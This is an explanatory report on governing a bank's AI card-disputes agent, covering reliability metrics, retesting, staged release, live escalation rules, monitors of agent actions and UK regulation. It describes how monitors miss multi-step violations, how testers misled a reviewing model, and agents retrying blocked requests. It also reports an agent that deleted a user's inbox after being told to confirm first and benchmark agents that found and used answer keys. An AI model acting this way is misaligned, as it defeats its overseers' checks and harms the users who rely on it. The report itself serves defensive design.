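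The researchers corrected this measure after four readers pointed out a mistake in the formula. In an earlier draft, the formula gave zero to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree. A bank that writes its own measures should first test them on made-up results for which it knows the right answer.

Fault robustness is an agent's success rate with faults injected into its tools, divided by its normal success rate and capped at 1. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, and eight of the 15 agents scored 1.00. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode it retries each failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. With the stated chances of recovery, only about 2% of calls would return a fault to the agent. Those calls also never execute, so the agent can safely repeat them. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent would correctly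 handle the more dangerous fault for a bank, in which a refund tool posts the money and then reports a timeout.

Rewording the instructions reduced success more. Scores on this test ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its successes.

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. The chance that a successful run had a higher confidence score than a failed one was between 54% and 75%, where 50% is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent, which succeeded in 80% of runs, was one of the two worst on this measure. Stated confidence is therefore a poor predictor of failure, which is a problem if it is used to decide when to hand a case to a person.

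### Is reliability really lagging?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, succeeded in 60.3% of runs on the airline tasks and scored 0.795 for outcome consistency, according to Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5, released four months later, succeeded in 79.5% and scored 0.829, according to Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was no more reliable overall than its predecessor.

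The two scales aren't equivalent, which weakens the comparison. An agent that improves from failing nearly every task to completing half of them at random becomes much more accurate and much less consistent. Most agents already score close to 1 on fault robustness, so that score can't rise far. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 was also clearly better than GPT-5.2 at telling its successes from its failures (72% against 57%).

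Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge such doubts in *New Paper*, a plain-language summary. They point out that a straight line through the results would reach full reliability in about three years, but they expect progress to slow as agents improve. They also think unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only at success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. The study doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Its methods will probably be more useful to a bank than its scores, since the bank has to measure its own agent with its own tools.

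### How many runs a retest needs

Suppose the old version of an agent succeeds in 95% of runs and the new one in 92%. The bank wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. If each version attempts its own random scenarios, the number of runs per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

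The bank can often manage with fewer by giving both versions the same scenarios. A scenario that both pass or both fail says nothing about which version is better, so the number of scenarios depends on the share d on which the results differ:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / 0.03²

| Effect of the change | Share with different results | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks 3% of scenarios, repairs none | 3% | About 260 |
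| Breaks 4%, repairs 1% | 5% | About 435 |
| Failures fall at random in both versions | 12.2% | About 1,060 |

Pairing therefore helps most when an agent fails the same scenarios each time. It saves nothing if the agent's failures are mostly random, as with the first of the two 95% agents above.

Detecting a change in a small failure rate takes many more runs. To notice that the agent's omission rate has doubled from 0.25% to the bank's limit of 0.5%, the bank would need about 9,400 unpaired runs of each version. At Nubank's speed, that is about 31 hours of simulation. The cost depends heavily on the price of a run. *AgentAssay* describes a hypothetical team that tests 50 scenarios 100 times each at $5 to $15 per run, or $25,000 to $75,000 for every change. The paper's own 7,605 test runs cost $227, or about three cents each.

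*AgentAssay* also adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. If the old version passes 95 of 100 runs and the new one passes 92, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 4, so the verdict is inconclusive. The bank should decide in advance how to handle an inconclusive result. For a change to how refunds work, it would be sensible to keep testing and not release.

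An overall success rate can also hide a serious regression. Suppose a change makes the agent fail every dispute over a cancelled subscription. If these are 2% of disputes, its success rate falls only from 95% to about 93.1%, and a comparison with 1,055 runs of each version would detect that drop less than half the time. But about 21 of the new version's runs would involve cancelled subscriptions and all would fail, so checking those disputes separately would reveal the regression. *CASPER* (2026) uses this approach, which it credits to earlier work on toxicity detection. It looks for regressions in slices, which are groups of related cases on which the system should do uniformly well or uniformly badly. A bank with 20 slices needs a stricter threshold for each, because 20 separate tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

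### Replaying an incident

Some faults can be tested without hundreds of runs. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a way to turn a recorded incident into a repeatable test. A full replay uses the recorded replies from the model and the tools, so the run repeats exactly. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, full replay reproduced each one identically 20 times without calling the model.

A replay that takes every reply from the record, however, can't show whether a fix works. *Chronicle* therefore runs the new code at chosen points and takes only the other replies from the record. On the six failures, these tests flagged the code without the fix and passed the code with it. They also passed harmless edits and flagged deliberately damaged versions of the fix that a full replay couldn't catch. Six failures is a small benchmark, but the approach suits the disputes agent's sudden fault well.

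Before installing the changed refund tool, the bank could replay recorded refund calls through it on a copy of the ledger, using a few calls for each of its 20 kinds of dispute. It would then compare the postings with the originals. The tool posts every refund for a cancelled subscription incorrectly, so a single recorded call of that kind would expose the fault before it affected any of the 560 customers. Replaying calls is less useful when a change affects what the agent says to the customer.

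### Fixing the agent until it passes

Retesting is most misleading when engineers keep changing the agent until it passes the scenarios that exposed the fault. Suppose 30 scenarios revealed the missing warning, and engineers try ten rewordings of the instructions, but the agent still omits the warning in 5% of runs with each one. Each rewording has a 21% chance of passing all 30 scenarios by luck, so there is a 91% chance that at least one of the ten will pass. The engineers would release that one, believing they had solved the problem.

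A fix can also work in the original case but be too narrow. If the agent were told to mention that refunds are temporary when a customer's goods haven't arrived, that would correct the error in the lamp dispute but not in disputes over cancelled subscriptions.

The remedy is to test the repaired agent on new scenarios of the same kind, which the engineers haven't seen. Someone else should write them, varying the purchase, the amount and the way the customer writes. For the missing warning, the scenarios might include a late sofa, a cancelled hotel booking and a payment taken twice. If the agent passes all 30 old scenarios but omits the warning in 6 of 120 new ones, its omission rate is still about 5% and the fix hasn't worked.

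Once engineers have read a held-back scenario to find out why the agent failed it, the bank should move it to the old scenarios and replace it with a new one. The bank should also keep its old scenarios, because it can compare versions of the agent fairly only on a set that stays the same.

Keeping scenarios away from the agent can be as difficult as keeping them away from the engineers. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* reports that the group withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. The group later found that agents attempting GAIA could open a folder containing the correct answers, and that many had gone straight to websites that host copies of the answers. At the bank, the equivalent mistake would be to store each scenario's expected end state in a database the agent's tools can search.

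### Changes that should trigger a retest

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically after a new model or supplier, new prompt templates, a different way of ranking search results, or a major update to the documents the system reads. The test checks for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive data and similar breaches, not for identical wording. The firm then accepts the new version or returns to the old one. Pan and colleagues would also retest after a change to a policy, tool, skill or workflow. If an agent changes its own configuration and keeps the change, they treat the agent as a new version that has to qualify again.

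For the disputes agent, the list might look like this:

| Change | How the bank finds out | What to run first |
|---|---|---|
| Model or its settings | Supplier's notice, version name in each trace, daily test set | Everything |
| Instructions or policy text | The bank's own change log | Scenarios for the rules concerned |
| A tool, or a system behind it | Change log of the team that owns it, nightly reconciliation | Replays of recorded calls for every kind of dispute |
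| Notes the agent keeps between runs | A log of what it keeps | The same scenarios with and without the notes |
| Law or card network rules | Compliance team | New checks, then the scenarios that use them |
| Mix of customers or disputes | Drift statistics | New scenarios |

A silent update by the supplier is the hardest change to notice. The bank should ask for a fixed version of the model and for notice of changes, and it should record the version name returned with every response. But the name may stay the same when the supplier changes the software that runs the model, so the bank also needs to test the agent on the same scenarios every day.

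*AgentAssay* gives an invented example in which an agent routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the supplier updates the model without saying so. A bank that ran 100 fixed scenarios a day and raised an alarm at 15 or more failures would almost certainly notice this drop on the first day, and would get a false alarm about once every eight months. With the same 100 scenarios a day, the bank would need about five days to detect a drop from 95% to 92%, provided it already knew the old success rate accurately.

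The daily test can compare how the agent works as well as whether it succeeds. *AgentAssay* summarises each trace as a short list of numbers describing features such as which tools the agent used. In its experiments, comparing these summaries detected 86% of the changes in behaviour, while pass or fail results detected none. A change in behaviour may be harmless or even an improvement, so detecting one is a reason to run the full retest, not to reject the new version.

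### Shadow runs

Before letting a new version move customers' money, the bank can run it in shadow. The current version (or a clerk, before the first launch) handles each dispute as usual, while the new version receives a copy of the customer's messages and the records. The new version can read data, but the software logs its requests to post a refund, file a claim or send a letter without executing them. At about 1,300 disputes a day, the bank gets some 9,300 pairs of results to compare in a week.

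A program can compare the account, amount and reason code in each pair. If the two versions differ on 2% of disputes, there will be about 187 cases to review, as many as the quality team can handle in a week. Reviewers should see both results without knowing which version produced which. Versions that agree may both be wrong, so the bank can't treat agreement as success.

Shadow runs get less realistic as the conversation goes on, because the customer is answering the current version's questions rather than the new one's. After the new version's first request to the refund tool is blocked, it also needs an invented reply to continue. Shadow runs are therefore a good test of where the agent would send a refund, but they don't reliably show whether it would give the warning before the customer agrees.

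### Staged release with a stopping rule

The new version can then take over real disputes in stages, a few at a time. The bank assigns each customer to a version at random, so that each stage has a normal mix of disputes and nobody with two disputes gets both versions. In this invented plan, each stage lasts a week.

| Stage | Share of disputes | Runs | What people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | About 187 | Every run |
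| 2 | 20% | About 1,870 | A random 187 |
| 3 | 100% | About 9,300 | A random 187 |

The bank writes down its stopping rule before stage 1 begins. It returns to the old version if one refund goes to the wrong account, if the nightly reconciliation confirms one wrong posting, or if reviewers find four missing warnings in stage 1. Assuming the reviewers miss nothing, if a version still omits the warning in 5% of runs, the last condition would stop it more than 98% of the time. The chance of wrongly stopping a version exactly at the 0.5% limit would be less than 2%.

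The small first stage would greatly reduce the harm from the sudden fault. If the new version posted every refund for a cancelled subscription wrongly, there would be a 98% chance of at least one such dispute in the first week. Even if nobody noticed until the end of the week, the fault would affect about four customers instead of 560. Staged release helps much less with misdirected refunds. If they occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one in the first two stages is about 19%.

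If the team decides how many missing warnings are too many only after it has seen three, the launch date will influence the answer. Extending a stage until the figures improve has the same effect. Stopping early is fine if the condition for doing so was in the rule from the start.

A stopping rule is useful only if the bank has something to return to. The bank has to keep the old version available, and clerks must be ready to take the disputes if the supplier has retired the model that version uses. Someone also has to finish the disputes the new version was already handling. Some harm, such as a refund taken back without warning, takes longer than three weeks to appear.

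### Rules on changing an approved system

US rules for medical devices let a manufacturer get some changes approved in advance. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

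The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system already on the market is substantially modified. A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't foresee in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented beforehand don't count as substantial modifications. A firm that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. These requirements don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

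Under both regimes, a firm benefits from describing its changes before it makes them. The main difference is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, while providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU's Act.

Neither regime covers the disputes agent. The Act's high-risk uses in finance include judging creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not card disputes. The bank could still write its own plan. For example, engineers might be free to reword a greeting once the frozen scenarios pass, while a new model would need the full retest, a shadow week and a staged release. A change that lets the agent handle larger refunds would alter what the bank approved, so it should go back to whoever gave that approval. A silent supplier update doesn't fit any such plan, because nobody at the bank decides to make it. When the daily test reveals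 one, the bank should treat it as a new model and, until the retest is finished, send disputes to clerks or limit the agent to actions the bank can undo.

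## Setting rules for live escalation

A version of the disputes agent that passes every retest may still try to send a refund to the wrong account. Later review can't recover money a stranger has already spent, so the bank has to check the request before the payment tool executes it. It can do this with an escalation rule, which pauses a run, blocks it or hands it to a person if a set condition is met during the run.

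### How a live rule works

The check belongs in the software that carries tool calls from the model to the bank's systems. When the agent in the lamp dispute requests a £64 refund, the software does the following:

1. It holds the request, including the amount and the account number.
2. It adds the request to the trace so far, which already contains the customer's messages, the policy lookup and everything the agent has told her.
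3. It evaluates each rule against that trace.
4. It then executes the request, returns it to the agent with a reason, holds it until a person decides, or hands the whole dispute to a clerk.
5. It records the request and the verdict, even if it blocked the request.

Telling an agent to ask first is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to.

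An agent can continue its run after an action is blocked. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate model reviews any action that would reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

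The bank should limit such retries, or the agent could keep rewording a bad request until one version passes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, turns to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running where nobody can answer, it ends the process, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Ending a disputes run that abruptly could leave a refund posted but no claim filed.

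### What can trigger a rule

The disputes agent might have these rules:

| Condition | Type | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The refund isn't going to the account that made the disputed payment | Fixed | Block it and alert a person |
| The agent requests a refund before giving the warning | Fixed | Return the request to the agent |
| The agent files a claim the customer hasn't agreed to | Fixed | Return the request to the agent |
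| The refund is £1,000 or more | Fixed | Hold it for approval |
| A judge model scores the run as probably wrong | Statistical | Hold the next change |
| Two refunds of one kind post wrongly in a day | Statistical | Stop all refunds of that kind |
| The agent can't tell which payment the customer means | Agent's own request | Hand the dispute to a clerk |

Fixed rules give the same answer every time. They can also prevent the common omission of the warning by blocking the refund tool until the warning appears in the trace. If a rule relies on a judge model to decide whether the agent's wording was good enough, the rule will be wrong whenever the model is. The bank can avoid this by having the software send an approved warning and then checking for that exact text.

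The account rule should catch every misdirected refund, provided it uses the right account number. The bank should take that number from the original payment, not from a customer record that the agent also reads. If that record were outdated, the agent would send the refund to the wrong account and the rule would not catch it.

Statistical triggers compare a score or count with a threshold that the bank has to choose. For the sudden fault, the software could read each posting back from the ledger and count the mismatches. This check runs after a refund has posted, so it doesn't help the first two customers, but it could spare most of the other 558.

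An agent's own requests for help are useful but unreliable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops); 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

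Tuan and Sanyal define a level of autonomy at which an agent acts within set boundaries and escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold. But agents' stated confidence doesn't reliably show whether they have succeeded, and an agent that confidently picks the £46 payment won't ask for help. To measure how often the agent asks when it should, the bank can run test disputes in which asking is the only right move, such as one with two identical £64 payments. The bank's other rules should work even if the agent never asks.

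### Data-protection duties as conditions on events

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) contains the most detailed test of fixed rules for a legal duty. Their monitor, C-Trace, checks whether a running agent complies with four principles of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

| Principle | Condition | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Using personal data for a purpose requires an earlier recorded consent to that purpose, unless the policy exempts it | A marketing email to a customer who only wanted support |
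| Purpose limitation | Every purpose must be on the declared list | An export to an undeclared analytics system |
| Data minimisation | A tool call may carry only the data its purpose needs | A date of birth attached to a refund |
| Erasure | After a deletion request, nothing may disclose that person's details | Reading back a deleted address |

The software labels each message and tool call with the types of personal data it contains and the purposes it serves. The conditions then refer to the order of events. For example, an event that serves a purpose needing consent must come after a recorded consent to that purpose. If a shopper writes that she agreed to marketing yesterday and the agent tries to send her a marketing email, C-Trace blocks the email because only the shop's own consent system can record consent.

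C-Trace can forward an event, block it, or redact it. To redact an event, it removes the unneeded data and checks the event again. It keeps one trace of accepted events for later checks and another, of everything the agent attempted, for auditors.

Kahani and colleagues tested it on a shopping assistant, an airline service agent, a medical records agent and a bank's onboarding agent. All four used the model gpt-4o-mini and had instructions not to refuse requests, so only the monitor could prevent a breach. Each agent went through 400 dialogues designed to cause breaches and 100 compliant ones, and 50 of the compliant dialogues were made to look suspicious.

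Without a monitor, every machine-generated attack on consent succeeded against three of the four agents. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that checks each event separately for personal data, still let through 92% to 100% of those attacks because it doesn't track whether the customer consented earlier. C-Trace stopped every breach and blocked no compliant dialogue.

That perfect score assumes that no labels are missing or wrong, which guarantees that the conditions catch every breach. When 10% of the data labels were randomly removed, up to 12% of breaches got through, depending on the agent and the principle. With half of the labels missing, up to 60% got through. When wrong labels were added at a 10% rate, between 0% and 16% of compliant dialogues triggered false alarms. At 16%, the bank would interrupt about 6,400 properly handled disputes a month.

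Evaluating the conditions added a median delay of 1.8 microseconds per event, and 3.6 microseconds or less for 95% of events. A bank that used a language model to label each message would also have to wait for that model.

The legal interpretation of each duty is also uncertain. A language model given only the GDPR's text matched the study's scoring on 88% of the breaches it checked, but on only 71% of those involving consent.

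### What such rules cannot express

C-Trace's conditions are all prohibitions. A duty to act by a deadline is harder to enforce, because an agent that does nothing produces no event to check. To enforce a duty to investigate a dispute promptly, the bank needs a timer that keeps running after the agent has finished. Kahani and colleagues also leave out duties that fall on the organisation as a whole, such as assessing the impact of its data use and reporting breaches.

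A rule that checks only one trace can't detect that an agent asks some groups of customers for more proof than others, or that a second agent has just spent the refund. It can confirm that the warning came before the refund, but not that the customer understood the warning.

Some breaches are spread over several steps that each look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor summary totals but not the underlying invoices. The agent copies invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a rule that checks only the last request would allow it. To catch the breach, the monitor has to track what the file was made from.

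Their monitor does this, and it caught 107 of 120 planted violations. It caught 95% of those visible in a single request and 86% of those that built up over several steps. Without its record of earlier steps, it caught 20% of the multi-step violations. When the monitor blocked requests, one agent's violations fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, but the number of legitimate tasks it completed also fell, from 104 to 100 out of 120.

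The monitor has a third verdict, "unknown", for requests it can't judge because records are missing. In a test with incomplete records, blocking these requests reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such requests to a person and stating what is missing. The bank could do that when the payment history fails to load.

### How many alerts are real

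Suppose the bank uses a judge model as a live trigger, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%. If a share p of runs fail, the share of alerts that are real is

p × 0.95 / (p × 0.95 + (1 − p) × 0.02)

The table shows this applied separately to the rare severe error and the common omission, at 40,000 disputes a month and 15 minutes per review.

| | Rare severe error | Common omission |
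|---|---|---|
| Failing runs | 4 | 2,000 |
| Real alerts | 3.8 | 1,900 |
| False alerts | 800 | 760 |
| All alerts | 804 | 2,660 |
| Share that are real | 0.5% | 71% |
| Reviewer hours | 201 | 665 |

The same trigger is useful for the other failure but nearly useless for misdirected refunds. Reviewers would spend as many hours on its refund alerts as they now spend on all 800 monthly reviews, and with about 200 false alerts for each real one, they would find it hard to stay attentive.

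A vendor's figure for the share of alerts that are real is therefore of little use unless the vendor also states how common failures were in the test. When Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor, 95.5% of its alerts were real, but half of the test cases were violations. The monitor raised false alerts on 5 of the 120 sound cases. With those error rates and the bank's four misdirected refunds a month, only about 0.2% of alerts would be real.

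A second check can remove many of the false alerts. In Claude Code, a fast model first flags suspicious actions, and a slower check then reasons about the flagged ones. On 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, Anthropic found that the second check cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But in a set of only 52 dangerous actions, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. At the rates after the second check, the bank would get about 163 alerts a month for misdirected refunds, which would take 41 hours to review, but the trigger would miss about one in six of these refunds.

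In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. This supports C-Trace's approach of accepting consent only from a dedicated record. Anthropic also hides the agent's messages from the check so that they can't influence it towards approval. The bank could do the same when it checks refunds, but a check on the warning has to see the warning, which is one of the agent's messages.

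For misdirected refunds, the account rule remains a better choice than any of these triggers.

### When the queue is full

A live alert has to reach a person while the customer waits, so the total hours needed each month are a poor guide to staffing. The trigger for the common omission raises about 89 alerts a day. If these arrive at random over a 12-hour day, they average 7.4 an hour. If each reviewer handles an average of four an hour, two can handle eight, which looks like enough based on averages alone.

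Two reviewers are not enough, because alerts sometimes arrive in bunches and some reviews take much longer than others. If review times follow an exponential distribution, a common assumption in queueing calculations, the average alert waits 87 minutes before anyone opens it. A third reviewer would cut the average wait to about five minutes. To keep waits that short, the bank has to pay for reviewers who are idle more than a third of the time.

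The sudden fault would overwhelm two reviewers. If the triggers caught 95% of the affected disputes, the fault would add about 25 alerts a day. Alerts would then arrive at 9.5 an hour, and the backlog would grow by about 18 alerts a day until someone fixed the fault.

The bank should decide in advance what happens when reviewers can't keep up. If unreviewed runs continue, the rule offers no protection when it is most needed, but making every run wait could leave hundreds of customers stuck behind false alarms. One option is to send new disputes of the affected kind to clerks instead of the agent once the oldest alert has waited 30 minutes. Reviewers should also open alerts about irreversible actions first.

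### People who approve actions live

People who have to approve an agent's actions tend to decide quickly and miss many problems. In Yan's experiment, 34 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day and had to decide whether to approve each of its 18 actions. They took about eight seconds per action and approved 40% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

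Better information helps. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The call, the user's instructions and a log of events | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
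| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from providing the facts at all. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, the volunteers let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they saw far more unsafe requests than a bank's reviewers would.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89% of them. Fatigue seemed to contribute, because testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

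The people also added little to the automatic check. They refused only six commands that it had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the check alone. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default in its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. In a developer's blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts wear people down, but points out that 11% of dangerous commands still got past the check and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

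Asking less often may not make people more careful. Another group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance for four types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. The rules reduced their prompts from 18 to about 11, but when the agent asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who were asked about every action. Perhaps having written the rules made them feel safer. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because the first group's own rules determined which actions they were asked about, and Yan assigned all later recruits to that group.

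### What laboratories see in use

The field data comes mostly from programmers supervising coding agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most requests are safe and a careful person would approve them too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more when they have something substantial to decide.

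People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitored agents depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had.

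Some users stop supervising altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

The bank's agent handles 1,300 disputes a day and moves money, unlike a single agent watched by a programmer who can often undo its mistakes. The bank should therefore have its agent ask for approval rarely, and only for decisions that matter. About 13 refunds a day are for £1,000 or more. Reviewing each one for four minutes, with the customer's account and the destination account side by side, would take about 27 hours a month.

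### What the bank must show about a rule

Before relying on a rule, the bank should test the whole chain from the trigger to the person who responds. The targets below are invented.

| What to show | How to test it | Target for the account rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Plant failures in a test environment | Stops all of 1,000 altered account numbers |
| False alarm rate | Run the rule on sound disputes | Holds fewer than 1 in 1,000, or 40 a month |
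| Time to a competent person | Send unannounced alerts, including at night | Someone opens 95% within 15 minutes |
| Power to stop the action | Have a reviewer stop all refunds in a drill | Takes effect within a minute, with no further sign-off |
| Safe state while waiting | Pause test runs after every tool call | No money moves and no deadline passes |

If the rule stops all 1,000 planted failures, its miss rate for failures of that kind is probably below 0.3%, but the rate for other kinds may differ. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewing model denied 99.3% of planted attacks that used hidden instructions to steal data or run harmful code, but only 90.3% of cases in which the agent overstepped on its own. They warn that the system provides no guarantees, and that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands.

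Tuan and Sanyal point out that human checks cause bottlenecks and can shift the work to people without the right expertise. A competent reviewer knows the dispute rules and can open the ledger. The reviewer also needs the power to stop the agent without asking a manager first, and needs targets that don't reward clearing alerts quickly.

The safe state depends on how far the run has got. If the software pauses the lamp dispute before the refund, no money moves, but the dispute record should already exist so that the bank knows when the customer reported the problem. If it pauses between the refund and the claim, the customer has her £64, but the bank could miss the card network's deadline. The software should pass any unfinished claim to a clerk well before that deadline. It should never treat an unanswered alert as approval for a payment.

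The bank should also tell the customer that a person is checking her dispute, when she will hear back, and how to reach someone if she needs the money urgently. The agent must not promise her a refund before the check is finished. Waiting burdens customers even when the check finds nothing wrong. With only two reviewers, the 760 customers whose sound disputes triggered the omission alert would wait a combined 1,100 hours a month.

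### Lessons from algorithmic trading

Financial regulators already have rules for fast automated systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems in a separate environment. A person designated by senior management must authorise each launch or substantial update. Firms remain fully responsible for software they buy from a supplier.

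During trading, automatic controls block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated staff member turns it back on. The trader in charge and an independent risk team monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. Firms must also have a kill function that immediately cancels any or all unexecuted orders, and must be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

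| Trading control | Equivalent for the disputes agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Block orders outside price and size limits | Block refunds with the wrong account or too large an amount | Yes |
| Disable after a set number of executions | Stop after a set number of refunds or wrong postings | Yes |
| Alert within five seconds | Alert as soon as a posting doesn't match | Yes for ledger entries, but not for errors that take judgement to recognise |
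| Cancel all unexecuted orders | Cancel all held refunds and stop new runs | Partly, because it can't recall a refund or a letter already sent |
| Test contact procedures outside trading hours | Send test alerts at night | Yes |
| Test at twice the peak volume of the last six months | Double the alerts as well as the disputes | Yes |

Trading controls work well partly because an order consists of a few exact values, such as a price and a quantity. A numerical limit can't determine whether an agent properly warned a customer, because that depends on language. A trading firm can also calculate its exposure in real time, while the bank may not learn for weeks that a customer misunderstood a refund.

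Detailed rules don't guarantee consistent practice. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, issued a briefing because national supervisors had taken different approaches to matters such as pre-trade controls and testing (ESMA, 2026).

The volume test would be especially useful for the bank if it included the reviewers. If omission alerts doubled, about 15 would arrive each hour. The three reviewers who normally keep the average wait to five minutes can handle only 12 an hour, so more than 30 customers would still be waiting at the end of the day.

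## Assembling the evidence for a regulator

By this stage the bank has review results, reconciliations, simulated runs, retests and drills, each probably held by a different team. A supervisor who asks whether the disputes agent is under control needs an answer that someone outside the bank can check. The bank therefore has to establish which rules apply to it, then explain how its evidence supports its conclusion.

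### What British regulators ask

Two binding regimes already cover the disputes agent at a British bank: the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for their parts of the business. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), both will stay as they are, though the law firm expects clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

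On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI, with 20 short case studies. The examples create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). They apply both to tools a firm builds and to tools it buys.

National Law Review (2026) reports that the FCA found some firms had launched AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear route for raising a problem. Others had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving a use of AI, which left gaps in the records an auditor would need. One firm did better by testing new wording for its complaint responses on a sample of customers before using it. The bank should do the same with its refund warning, because an agent can give the warning in every run and still leave customers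 confused.

According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), senior managers must understand enough to challenge technical experts, though the FCA doesn't expect them to know every technical detail. The FCA also warns firms not to rely too heavily on a person stepping in to prevent bad outcomes, and suggests they consider changing the AI system instead. This advice is sensible because people approved many dangerous actions in the experiments on live approval.

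The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA has added expectations for agents. Firms should be able to show how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, called for continuous, conditional assurance in her speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, on the day the examples came out. A natural reading of "conditional" is that the bank's approval lasts only while certain conditions hold, such as an unchanged model and a working ledger check. If one of them failed, the bank would restrict the agent and retest it before lifting the restriction.

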